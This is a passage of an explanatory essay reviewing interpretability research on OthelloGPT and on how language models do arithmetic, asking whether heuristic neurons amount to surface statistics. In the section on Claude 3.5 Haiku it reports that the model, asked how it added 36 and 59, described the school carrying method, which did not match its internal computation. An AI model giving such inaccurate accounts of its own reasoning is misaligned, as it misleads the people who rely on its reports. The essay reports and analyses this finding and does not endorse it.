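A case study that accompanied the report, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, followed the neuron through 50 games. The neuron was active in 44 of them when a player placed a disc on A4. It was inactive in the other six, the only games in which B4 or C4 was still empty. In 37 of the 44, B4 and C4 belonged to the player who had just moved, so the push was correct. In the other seven, at least one of the two squares belonged to the opponent and the neuron misfired.

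In all seven games, the network still reached the right answer, but in most of them it needed more layers. In one game, both B4 and C4 belonged to the player about to move. With the layers numbered from 0, the probe read both squares as "theirs" after layer 2, gave no clear answer after layer 3, and read "mine" after layer 4. None of the seven games took more layers than that. The case study doesn't identify the neurons that made the correction.

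It does trace what keeps the A4 neuron silent when B4 is empty. Three attention heads, which move information between positions, check the earlier moves for B4. If B4 hasn't been played, a first-layer neuron activates and suppresses the A4 neuron. The author did not look for the corresponding mechanism for C4.

An Othello program would normally use one procedure to find enclosed discs in every direction from any square. The interim report found that the A4 rule, by contrast, does not carry over to other places on the board, so the model must use other neurons to handle a disc placed on A5.

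The rule also explains only part of the computation in its own column. In the move the case study examined most closely, the probe's reading of C4 changed from undecided to "theirs" between the first two layers, and the signal from A4 through this neuron explained 20 to 25 per cent of that change. The next two largest contributors, which also push squares below A4 towards "theirs", accounted for about another 30 per cent of the second layer's direct contribution.

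### From the board to the legal moves

The 2024 group found clearer rules in the later layers, where the network turns the board into predictions. They listed 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, such as an empty square with two enemy discs to its right, followed by one of the player's own. They then looked for neurons that are active exactly when at least one of a small set of these patterns is present. They gave each neuron an F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the neuron is active in all of those cases and no others. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered about three quarters of the patterns.

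Each of these neurons has a small effect on the output. When the group switched off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6, the probability of its move fell by 1.5 per cent on average, while that of other moves hardly changed. Switching off a pattern neuron in the last layer instead raised the probability of its move by 15 per cent on average. The group suggested that these last-layer neurons even out the predictions, since random play makes all legal moves equally likely. They also found neurons that respond to how far the game has progressed, whatever the moves were. These could provide a useful cue, because corner squares are never legal in the first few moves.

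The group wrote that they "cannot rule out" that the network has also learned a single succinct algorithm. They had traced one rule for the ownership of squares in detail, and the claim that many similar rules produce the whole board is an extrapolation from it. The small effects of the pattern neurons are what one would expect if many neurons together compute the board, but they would also be small if an undiscovered mechanism computed most of it.

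### How well the board has held up

Several later studies tested the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board. A high probe score is weaker evidence for this claim if simple features of the move list can already predict the board. For example, many discs never flip, so their owner is simply whoever placed them. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared the results of four well-known probing studies, including the one on Othello, with what the input text alone can predict. Some of the claims held up, while the text itself largely explained others. This problem affects the editing experiments less, because they test whether the network uses the information, not only whether a probe can read it.

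Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, asked whether the network holds a second copy of the board that the probes had missed. They removed the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new linear probe on what was left. Its accuracy was 33 per cent, no better than chance, compared with 99.4 per cent before the removal. The network therefore seems to have only one linear representation of the board at that layer.

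In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) looked for a world model without using probes. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into another's. The aligned activations were very similar, and a plot of them reflected the layout of the board. Yuan and Søgaard consider this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, which seems too generous. Their result makes it less likely that the board representation was peculiar to one network, but models trained on the same games could also share features other than a board, and similarity alone doesn't show that a model uses those shared features. The editing experiments of 2022 and 2023 are still better evidence that a model uses its representation of the board.

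Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models for two moves in a row. When the models were trained on the full synthetic data, fewer than 0.1 per cent of single moves were illegal, but the error rate for two moves was between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. When they were trained on games from real championships, the two-move error rate was between 22 and 37 per cent.

Training on championship games has caused problems elsewhere too. There are only about 140,000 of these games, and the players choose moves to win. In the 2022 study, the network trained on them made illegal top predictions 5.17 per cent of the time, and its internal board was harder to read. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts a further finding by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. A network trained on championship games could treat a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another that led to the same board.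 The strong evidence for an internal board therefore comes from networks trained on millions of random games, and it does not show that every network trained on Othello has an equally good one.

### How much of the network the rules explain

Two members of the 2024 group worked with Singh on the 2025 study, which searched for rules automatically. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a decision tree, a flow chart that predicts the neuron's activation from at most four successive yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

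They also tested individual patterns by choosing a square and a pattern that makes a move there legal, then switching off the neurons whose trees respond to that pattern. For the 48 squares away from the centre, the move lost more than nine tenths of its probability in 34 per cent of the positions where this pattern made it legal, compared with only 8 per cent of those where a different pattern did. So the neurons do roughly what their rules describe, but in most positions where the chosen pattern made the move legal, it kept at least a tenth of its probability without them. Singh and colleagues infer that there are other mechanisms they have not found.

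Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, may have found some of them. Maar considered a more general form of flipping rule, in which a given number of discs in a given direction is followed by a disc of the other player. According to Singh and colleagues, Maar identified circuits that carry changes of ownership across the board from one move to the next, and these circuits do not work by the kind of rules that Singh's trees can capture. This is mild evidence against the idea that each neuron stands for one clean rule, though Maar's study is also a forum post.

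The representation may also be more orderly than a list of separate squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, showed that one can rebuild the linear probes for all the squares from a common set of parts: a vector for each square, a vector for each colour, and a matrix that combines the two. The square vectors partly reflect the geometry of the board. This finding concerns how the network stores the board, so many local rules could still compute what it stores.

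The network's mistakes are only weak evidence about how it finds legal moves. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but rises to 7.1 per cent by the 58th move. A short program for Othello would not get worse as the board fills up, while a collection of rules might, if it covers crowded positions less well. But the 2023 study found that the board is also harder to read late in the game, so the errors could begin there, whichever method the network uses.

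Two independent methods of editing the board representation provide good evidence that it exists and affects the model's predictions. The account of how the network computes the board is still a conjecture, based on one well-traced rule in the early layers and many well-fitting rules in the later layers. Even people who accept this account disagree about its significance. Melanie Mitchell takes the heuristics as a reason to doubt that there is a world model, while others reply that local rules suit a network that has only eight layers to work out up to 60 moves of flipping.

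## What was found inside language models doing arithmetic?

Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves, so the findings about it don't show whether a model trained on ordinary text also relies on many narrow rules. Arithmetic is a good test because a model could plausibly memorise the answers, use a single algorithm such as column addition, or use a bag of heuristics. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues traced the calculation down to single neurons and concluded that the models use a bag of heuristics. Other researchers have studied addition in some of the same models and found what they consider an algorithm.

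### The parts that calculate

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, four general language models, without giving them any extra training on arithmetic. Each prompt consisted of two whole numbers from 0 to 300 with one of the four basic operators between them, followed by an equals sign, as in "226 − 68 =". The numbers and the answer were always single tokens, so the model had to finish the calculation before producing its next token and couldn't write out any steps. Some of the models were much better at this than others:

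| Share of correct answers | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Division here ignores remainders. Half of the division problems have the answer 0, which flatters the weaker models.

To find the circuit for arithmetic, the researchers ran a model on one problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded its activations. They then ran it on "226 − 68 =", but replaced the output of one attention head, or of one layer's neurons, with the recorded values. If this made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, the replaced part mattered to the calculation.

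In Llama3-8B, the first layer's neurons add information about each number. For example, one is active for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. A few attention heads then copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, the equals sign. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer at the last position. Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

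To measure how much of the model's behaviour this circuit explains, Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average activations over many problems. Let NL be the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. The "faithfulness" of a circuit c is then

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every part replaced by its average. NL(M) is 1, because the researchers used only problems that the model had answered correctly. If NL were 0.50 with everything replaced and 0.98 with only the circuit intact, F would be 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96.

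The reported average faithfulness across the four operators was also 0.96. Faithfulness is only a proxy for accuracy, because whenever the normalized logit (NL) is below 1, another token has a higher logit than the correct answer. A score of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit on its own solves 96 per cent of the problems.

In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it, so the researchers analysed four separate circuits, each with 3,200 neurons across 16 layers.

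### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

One neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B is highly active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the tokens in that range. For 226 − 68, this leaves 31 candidates, which other rules can narrow down. The following combination of rules is invented, but Nikankin and colleagues reported each type of rule in it.

A rule for results that end in 8 leaves 158, 168 and 178. If the first number is between 220 and 229 and the second is between 60 and 69, the result must be between 151 and 169, which eliminates 178. A rule for results with a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 then leaves only 158.

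The real neurons don't strike out candidates, however, but add to their scores, like the rules in the weekday example. If every rule adds one point, the totals for five possible answers are:

| Rule | 158 | 162 | 168 | 178 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result from 150 to 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Numbers in 220–229 and 60–69 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder 2 on division by 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
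| Sum | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adding points makes the method more tolerant of errors. If a neuron for results from 160 to 190 fired by mistake on this problem, 162, 168 and 178 would only tie with 158, and one more correct rule could break the tie. If rules eliminated candidates instead, the same mistake would permanently rule out 158.

The table simplifies the third rule. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often output features that later neurons can use, rather than raising the scores of suitable answers themselves, so this row shows the joint effect of several neurons.

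Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons into five types of rule:

- **Range.** One of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain interval.
- **Remainder.** A number or the result leaves a certain remainder. One neuron in the multiplication circuit responds to multiples of 13 and raises the scores of 585, 936 and 546, among others.
- **Digit pattern.** Certain digits stand in certain places, for instance a 1 in the hundreds and a 2 in the units.
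- **Identical numbers.** Both numbers are the same. In subtraction, such neurons can promote the answer 0.
- **Several results.** The neuron promotes two to four unrelated answers, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8. The researchers used this type only for division.

A program then tested every important neuron against every rule. For a rule that fits k problems, it compared those problems with the k problems on which the neuron was most active. For rules that promote answers directly, it also considered how strongly the neuron raised the score of the correct answer. A neuron matched the rule if the two sets overlapped by at least 60 per cent. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operator, 91 per cent matched at least one rule.

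The 60 per cent threshold is harder to meet for narrow rules than for broad ones. "The first number is even" fits about half of all addition problems, so a neuron whose activity had nothing to do with evenness would still reach about 50 per cent overlap. The researchers chose 60 per cent after estimating by hand how many false matches and missed matches different thresholds produced. The 91 per cent figure therefore suggests that most of these neurons have a recognisable pattern, but not that they follow a rule exactly.

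### Switching the rules off

To test these labels, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that matched a given rule. They compared 100 problems that fit the rule with 100 that didn't, all of which the model normally solved. For most rules, accuracy fell more on the problems that fit the rule. The average drop was 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent.

That effect is substantial, but most answers were still correct. The researchers say this is because some neurons don't activate on every problem their rule should cover, and because several unrelated rules support each answer, so the others can make up for the loss of one.

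In a second experiment, they therefore started from the individual problem. They used only its two numbers and the correct answer to work out which rules should apply, then switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons matched to other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of the chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This is stronger evidence than the match between neurons and rules, because the rule labels predicted which neurons the model needed for a particular problem.

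The models' mistakes fit the account less neatly. In a comparison of 50 correctly and 50 incorrectly answered problems, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, although one would expect a bag of heuristics with gaps to fail on problems to which few rules apply. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly stronger on the problems the model got right. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that errors arise mainly because the rules promote the right answer too weakly. The evidence is only suggestive, since the difference was slight and almost any account would predict a weaker push towards the right answer on problems the model gets wrong.

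The researchers also checked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many stages of its training, and the researchers examined those from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to step 143,000, the last. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would keep their role to the end accounted for 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution on average. Switching off the neurons for a problem's rules was as damaging at early stages as at later ones, so the researchers found no sign of a different mechanism that faded later.

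### The verdict and its limits

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but something in between.

The case against memorised answers is strong, at least for Llama3-8B. There are 90,601 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 300, but only 3,200 neurons in the later layers perform most of the computation. Many of these neurons respond to hundreds or thousands of problems that share a numerical property. The paper describes the rules themselves as "memorized", but a stored rule for results between 150 and 180 covers many subtractions, whether or not they appeared in the training text.

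The case against a unified algorithm is weaker. It rests on the variety of the rules, the lack of any order among them, and the models' imperfect accuracy. But a transformer has to carry out any algorithm with neurons that each do a small part of it, so a collection of narrow neurons could also be the components of a more regular algorithm. Imperfect accuracy is also weak evidence, because a sound procedure that runs on imprecise numbers makes mistakes too.

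The paper acknowledges two further limits. The researchers defined the types of rule themselves, from patterns they could recognise, so they may have missed the abstractions the model actually uses. All four models also receive a number such as 226 as one token. Column addition works on separate digits, which these models would first have to extract. A model that receives one digit at a time might calculate differently.

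The circuits also come only from problems that the models solved. This matters little for Llama3-8B, which solved 96 per cent of the subtractions, but Pythia solved only 4 per cent, so the findings about its subtraction cover a small part of the task.

Nikankin and colleagues also suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to how developers design and train models, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. Llama3-70B appears to use heuristics too, yet it solves 99 per cent of the multiplication problems, compared with 84 per cent for the smaller Llama. The larger model does worse on division, so size doesn't help everywhere, but a bag of heuristics can evidently be very accurate within a limited range.

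### Numbers as waves

A few months earlier, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had described the calculation quite differently. Zhou, Fu and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL, an older model, extra training on addition until it solved 99.7 per cent of new problems. The problems used numbers up to 260 and were phrased in words, such as "Put together 15 and 93."

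When the researchers read off the model's best guess after each layer, the guesses between layers 20 and 30 were usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct answer. Later layers refined the guess. Some parts of the network raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of all numbers that leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number, such as all even numbers.

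Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into a sum of regular waves, makes the two jobs easy to separate. The scores of all possible answers form a curve over the number line. A wave that repeats every 2 numbers can raise the scores of all even numbers, and one that repeats every 10 can raise the scores of all numbers ending in 8. A long wave has a broad hump that raises the scores of numbers of roughly the right size. For 15 + 93, the sum of just the five largest waves peaked at 108.

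To test whether the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long or the short ones from its intermediate results. They counted a wave as short if it repeats at least once every 10 numbers or so.

| Accuracy after removal | From the neurons' output | From the attention heads' output | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long waves | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short waves | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

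The model also made the expected kinds of errors. Without the long waves in the neurons' output, it tended to get the last digit right but miss by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short waves in the attention heads' output, it missed by less than 6. This is good causal evidence that the model works out the answer's rough size and exact remainder partly separately.

The short waves seem to come from training on ordinary text. The same network, trained only on addition from random weights, had none of them. It reached only 94.4 per cent accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version of GPT-2 trained the same way reached 54 per cent, but it reached 100 per cent when the researchers gave it the number vectors that a text-trained model had learned.

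Nikankin and colleagues object that the main model had received extra training on addition and that the waves are only part of a more complex mechanism. Zhou and colleagues did find similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2 without extra training, when the prompt included four solved examples, but they didn't repeat the removal experiment on them in the same detail.

### Addition on a set of dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went further and proposed an algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, the models represent a number a by its position on a straight line and on four dials, which repeat after T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps:

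helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each T]

C is a matrix that the researchers fitted to the model's activations. A line combined with a circle gives a spiral, hence "helix".

Two numbers can be added by adding their angles on each dial. On the dial with 10 positions, each step is 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, so the sum ends in 5. On the dial with 100 positions, the same procedure gives 95. This dial would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The dials with fewer positions help to prevent this. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the models use dials because GPT-J's representation of numbers along a straight line is too imprecise for reliable addition.

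The evidence that the models use the helix comes from experiments that changed their activations. In one, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with values for the right one. Inserting the activations GPT-J produces for the right number raised the right answer's score by up to 8.3 points. Inserting only the fitted helix, which has nine components, raised it by up to 7.2 points. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result isn't due merely to the flexibility of the helix formula.

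In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answer.

The account has a gap at its centre, however. Kantamneni and Tegmark don't know how the neurons combine two helices into one. They suspect that the neurons use identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

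but they could not isolate this step in the model. The helix of the sum also explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they think it likely that this model uses modified algorithms. They allow that turning the dials could be one method among several even where a model does use it.

GPT-J's mistakes are evidence that it does not use column addition. When it answered with a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 also ends up 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. GPT-J's answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common on such sums. The researchers traced these errors to the last stage, where the scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the answer also score highly.

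### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar division of labour in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum, while another determines its last digit exactly. If the first path narrowed the sum to between 90 and 99, a last digit of 5 would leave only 95.

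When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn the calculation itself without such guidance. The explanation fits the parrot critique better than the calculation does, because it is the sort of text that usually follows such a question and doesn't match what the network did.

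The evidence for the two paths is partly indirect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trace such paths in a simplified replacement model, which only approximates the original, and then test their hypotheses by intervening on the original. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, so the addition example doesn't show that Claude adds all numbers this way.

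### Rival accounts, or one mechanism at several levels?

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, who tested heuristic neurons on equations, code and word problems, list the helix and the two paths as alternatives to the heuristic account. For addition, though, the accounts overlap a good deal:

| Rule that a neuron follows | Counterpart among the waves and dials | Counterpart in Claude's two paths |
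|---|---|---|
| Result lies in a certain range | Long waves; the line and the dial of 100 | Rough size |
| Result ends in 5 | Waves of period 10; the dial of 10 | Last digit |
| Result is odd | Waves of period 2; the dial of 2 | Part of the last digit |
| Result is a multiple of 8 | None | None |

The heuristic account also needs something like the helix, because a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 must receive input that indicates roughly what the result will be. The label "range" describes when the neuron is active but doesn't explain how it detects the range. Kantamneni and Tegmark offer a partial explanation for GPT-J. They approximated the input to its most important neurons as a sum of waves in a, b and a + b. When this approximation replaced the real inputs, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance. A neuron whose input came mainly from the wave in a +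 b that repeats every 10 would appear to follow a rule about the last digit.

The overlap is partial. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons for multiples of 8 and 13, which match none of the four dials, and the helix explains GPT-J's performance less well on tasks such as multiplying by 1.5. The findings also differ on which parts of the model perform the computation. In the retrained GPT-2-XL, the attention heads contribute much of the information about the last digit, whereas the main heads in Llama3-8B only copy the numbers and the operator.

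Some differences between the studies may be due to their choice of problems. GPT-J solved 80.5 per cent of the sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it, but only 23 per cent of those in the other study, which went up to 300 and used a prompt without instructions. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J represents numbers from 100 upwards differently from smaller ones. The helix may therefore describe how the model adds in a range where it does well, while the heuristic account also covers problems it often gets wrong.

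The main disagreement is whether the neurons together carry out one short procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they do, because turning the dials works the same way for every pair of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues see only an unordered collection of rules. Their experiments don't settle this, because switching off the neurons for sums that end in 8 should harm those sums whoever is right. The frequent answers that are off by 10 don't settle it either, because we would expect them both from a misread dial and from a collection in which the rules for the last digit outweigh those for the range.

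Whether GPT-J adds small numbers with a unified algorithm or a bag of heuristics probably depends on how its neurons combine two numbers into a representation of their sum, a step nobody has isolated. If the same neurons carry out the same operation for all pairs of numbers, GPT-J has a unified algorithm for small sums, and the heuristics are what its parts look like when examined individually. If different groups of neurons handle different ranges and their combined effects only approximate a rotation, the helix is a good summary of what a bag of heuristics computes.

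## Are local heuristics the same as surface statistics?

To get from the findings on Othello and arithmetic to a vindication of the stochastic parrot critique, one needs an argument like this:

- **Premise 1.** Language models run on local heuristics, narrow rules that each cover a limited range of cases.
- **Premise 2.** Local heuristics are surface statistics.
- **Conclusion.** Language models run on surface statistics.

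The conclusion is close to the strong reading of the stitching claim. The first premise generalises from a board game and simple sums, and even there the evidence has gaps, but we can grant it for now. The argument then depends on the second premise, which seems plausible at first because some heuristics clearly are surface statistics. When Nikankin and colleagues looked for arithmetic rules, they built on work by Mor Geva and others, who had found neurons that are active for particular topics or n-grams (short sequences of tokens) and promote suitable continuations. For example, a neuron might be active after "The cat is on the" and promote "mat".

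A rule is local if it covers few cases, and it belongs to the surface if it depends only on which tokens occur where. "A word that has appeared once in a text is likely to appear again" is a surface rule, but it isn't local because it applies to almost any text. "The result lies between 150 and 180" is local, since it applies to a small share of subtractions, but it describes a quantity rather than the tokens. We therefore can't assume that local heuristics are surface statistics, and have to check the rules that researchers found.

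Three questions can help distinguish a local heuristic from a surface statistic. Does the rule respond to strings of tokens, or to the quantities and states the tokens represent? Does it still work when the wording or notation changes? Does it apply to inputs that never occurred in training?

### Strings, or quantities and states?

A surface statistic can be described without mentioning what the text is about, so we can test whether each rule is one by trying to state it in terms of tokens alone.

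| What activates the neuron | Stated in tokens alone | Stated in terms of the board or the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, early layer | A4 is the last move, and B4 and C4 appear earlier in the record | A disc has just landed on A4, and the two squares below it are occupied |
| Othello, later layers | No short statement, because the colours depend on the whole game | An empty square has two enemy discs to its right, then one of the player's own |
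| Subtraction, range | A list of 4,216 pairs of number tokens | The result lies between 150 and 180 |
| Subtraction, identical numbers | The same token stands on both sides of the minus sign | A number minus itself |

The A4 neuron is more superficial than its description suggests. Apart from the four squares in the middle, a square is occupied exactly when its name appears earlier in the record. The network can therefore detect the condition by checking for three tokens, and the attention heads do this for B4. Skeptics can fairly count this part of the rule as a surface pattern.

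However, the neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", even though the record doesn't include who owns each square. A surface statistic would instead connect the three tokens with the move that usually comes next. The neurons in later layers respond to arrangements of colours that can arise from a huge number of games, so no short list of tokens can identify those arrangements.

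The prompts "226 − 68 =" and "160 − 3 =" have no number in common, but both activate the same neuron because their results fall in its range. A description of this neuron that didn't mention quantities would have to list every pair of numbers that activates it, and there are 4,216 such pairs for numbers from 0 to 300. Even a rule about last digits is less superficial than it looks, because Llama3-8B receives 158 as one token and 168 as another. Nothing in the input shows that both end in 8, so the model must have learned that they have something in common.

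The rule for identical numbers fails the test because it only has to detect a repeated token. A bag can contain both rules that pass and rules that fail, and the second premise is false if much of the model's performance depends on rules that are not about tokens.

### The same calculation in symbols, Python and words

A rule tied to strings should stop working when the strings change. In July 2026 Naganna and colleagues tested this for arithmetic in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. They posed each problem as an equation, as Python code and as a word problem, and wrote every prompt so that the answer was the next token.

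For each of the three formats and each operation, the researchers ranked neurons in the second half of Llama-3-8B by how much they affected the answer. They used 100 solved problems for the ranking and another 100 for testing. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when lower-ranked neurons were included. The formats seem to share a core set of neurons, while other neurons matter more in one format than in another. The earliest layer at which a linear probe could read the answer was also the same in all three formats.

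To test whether the core neurons shared across formats are enough for the model to do arithmetic, the researchers replaced the activations of all other neurons in these layers with averages. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons restored nearly all of the model's performance once the rankings included 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed more. Removing only the shared neurons made performance fall rapidly, whereas removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

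One experiment used problems that the model solved in one format and got wrong in another. The researchers recorded the shared neurons' activations during the successful run and copied them into the failed one. When the failed problem was an equation and the solved version was code or a word problem, copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction. In multiplication it corrected 80 to 85 per cent. In division it corrected about 90 per cent when the activations came from word problems, but the figure varied when they came from code. Copying random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

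Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures in one format come mostly from the state of a shared circuit, not from a separate circuit for that format. This conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows. The successful run had already solved the problem, so the activations copied from it probably contain the answer. Copying them shows that the model uses the answer in the same way in both formats, but not what went wrong in the original calculation. Transfers from a successful run on a different problem would help settle this. The researchers included that comparison in their design, but their discussion of the results compares same-problem transfers only with transfers of random neurons.

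The study also labelled the shared neurons by type of rule, separately for each format. For addition problems, 54 per cent of these neurons got exactly the same labels in all three formats, compared with about 5 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels. For multiplication problems, only 20 per cent did, compared with about 2 per cent with shuffled labels. The labels usually overlapped even when they were not identical, so most of these neurons seem to keep roughly the same role across formats.

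This evidence counts against the second premise, because a rule about the string "226 − 68 =" would be useless in a story about someone who has 226 apples and gives away 68. But it comes from elementary tasks and three models in one family, none of them trained as assistants. The researchers examined only neurons at the last token and left the attention heads and the first half of the network intact, so the parts that extract the numbers from a story or a line of code could still depend heavily on wording. The numbers were presumably always written as digits, since the researchers chose models that receive every number up to 999 as one token. A model might do worse with "two hundred and twenty-six".

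The failures are also evidence for the other side. A model that had simply understood the problem would not need repairs when someone rewrites it. The shares of 2,520 multiplications that each model solved show how much the format matters:

| Model | Equation | Python | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

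A critic can reasonably say that such a model is sensitive to the surface form of its input. The study suggests that much of this sensitivity comes from the inputs the rules receive, while the rules themselves respond to quantities.

Othello-GPT has only one notation, so the nearest equivalent to changing the notation is reaching the same board through a different sequence of moves. The pattern neurons in its later layers do well on this test, because they respond to what is on the board regardless of the moves that produced it. The network trained on championship games does worse, because its output for the same board could differ depending on the opening. At least some of what that network learned was apparently about the record of moves rather than the board.

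### Inputs that never occurred in training

How many sums would a model have to store if it had memorised addition? For whole numbers with a sum of at most 1,000, the number of pairs is

1,001 + 1,000 + … + 1 = 501,501

The circuit that Nikankin and colleagues studied has 3,200 important neurons in its later layers, or one for every 157 sums. If the model solves most of these sums, as it did for numbers up to 300, it can't have a separate neuron for each one.

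The count is weaker evidence against a look-up table than it may seem. The number of problems falls from about half a million to about 251,000 if the model treats 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as the same problem. More important, a look-up table doesn't need one neuron per entry. Each neuron in Llama3-8B has thousands of weights, and different combinations of active neurons can represent different entries, so 3,200 neurons might well store half a million answers. The neurons' response patterns are still better evidence against a table.

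The count also doesn't show that any of these sums were absent from the model's training data. Half a million short sums are very few compared with the trillions of tokens in a modern training set, which may have included most of them. GPT-2-XL provides clearer evidence, because it solved nearly all the sums that Zhou and colleagues had held back from its training. So does the Othello network, which handled an opening that was not in its training data.

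These results rule out memorisation but not surface statistics. Suppose "slept" often follows "the old dog", "the brown dog" and "the tired dog" in a training text. A program could learn that "slept" tends to follow "the [any word] dog". It could then complete "the striped dog" without having seen the phrase, using a rule that is entirely about tokens. So showing that a model handles new inputs isn't enough to decide whether the second premise is true. We also need to know what kind of rule it uses to handle them, and how much rules about tokens can achieve.

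### How far simple n-gram rules go

The best evidence for the skeptics on this point comes from Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, who measured how often simple rules about tokens agree with a transformer. He trained one model on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4, and a larger one on Wikipedia. His rules use at most the last seven tokens of a text. Each rule keeps some of them, drops others, and replaces others with a wildcard that matches any token. The probability of a next token t is then a simple ratio of counts in the training text:

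p(t) = (times the pattern occurs with t after it) / (times the pattern occurs)

There are 378 distinct rules of this kind. For every prediction, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's, then checked whether both gave the highest probability to the same token. In one new story, for example, the transformer gave "play" the highest probability after "Roxy loved to". So did the rule that matches a full stop, any token, and then "loved to".

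| How often the favourite tokens agree | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 378 rules, selected for each prediction | 78.9% | 67.7% |
| One procedure, fixed in advance | 56.7% | 43.9% |

The procedure in the second row always uses the longest run of up to seven recent tokens that occurs in the training text.

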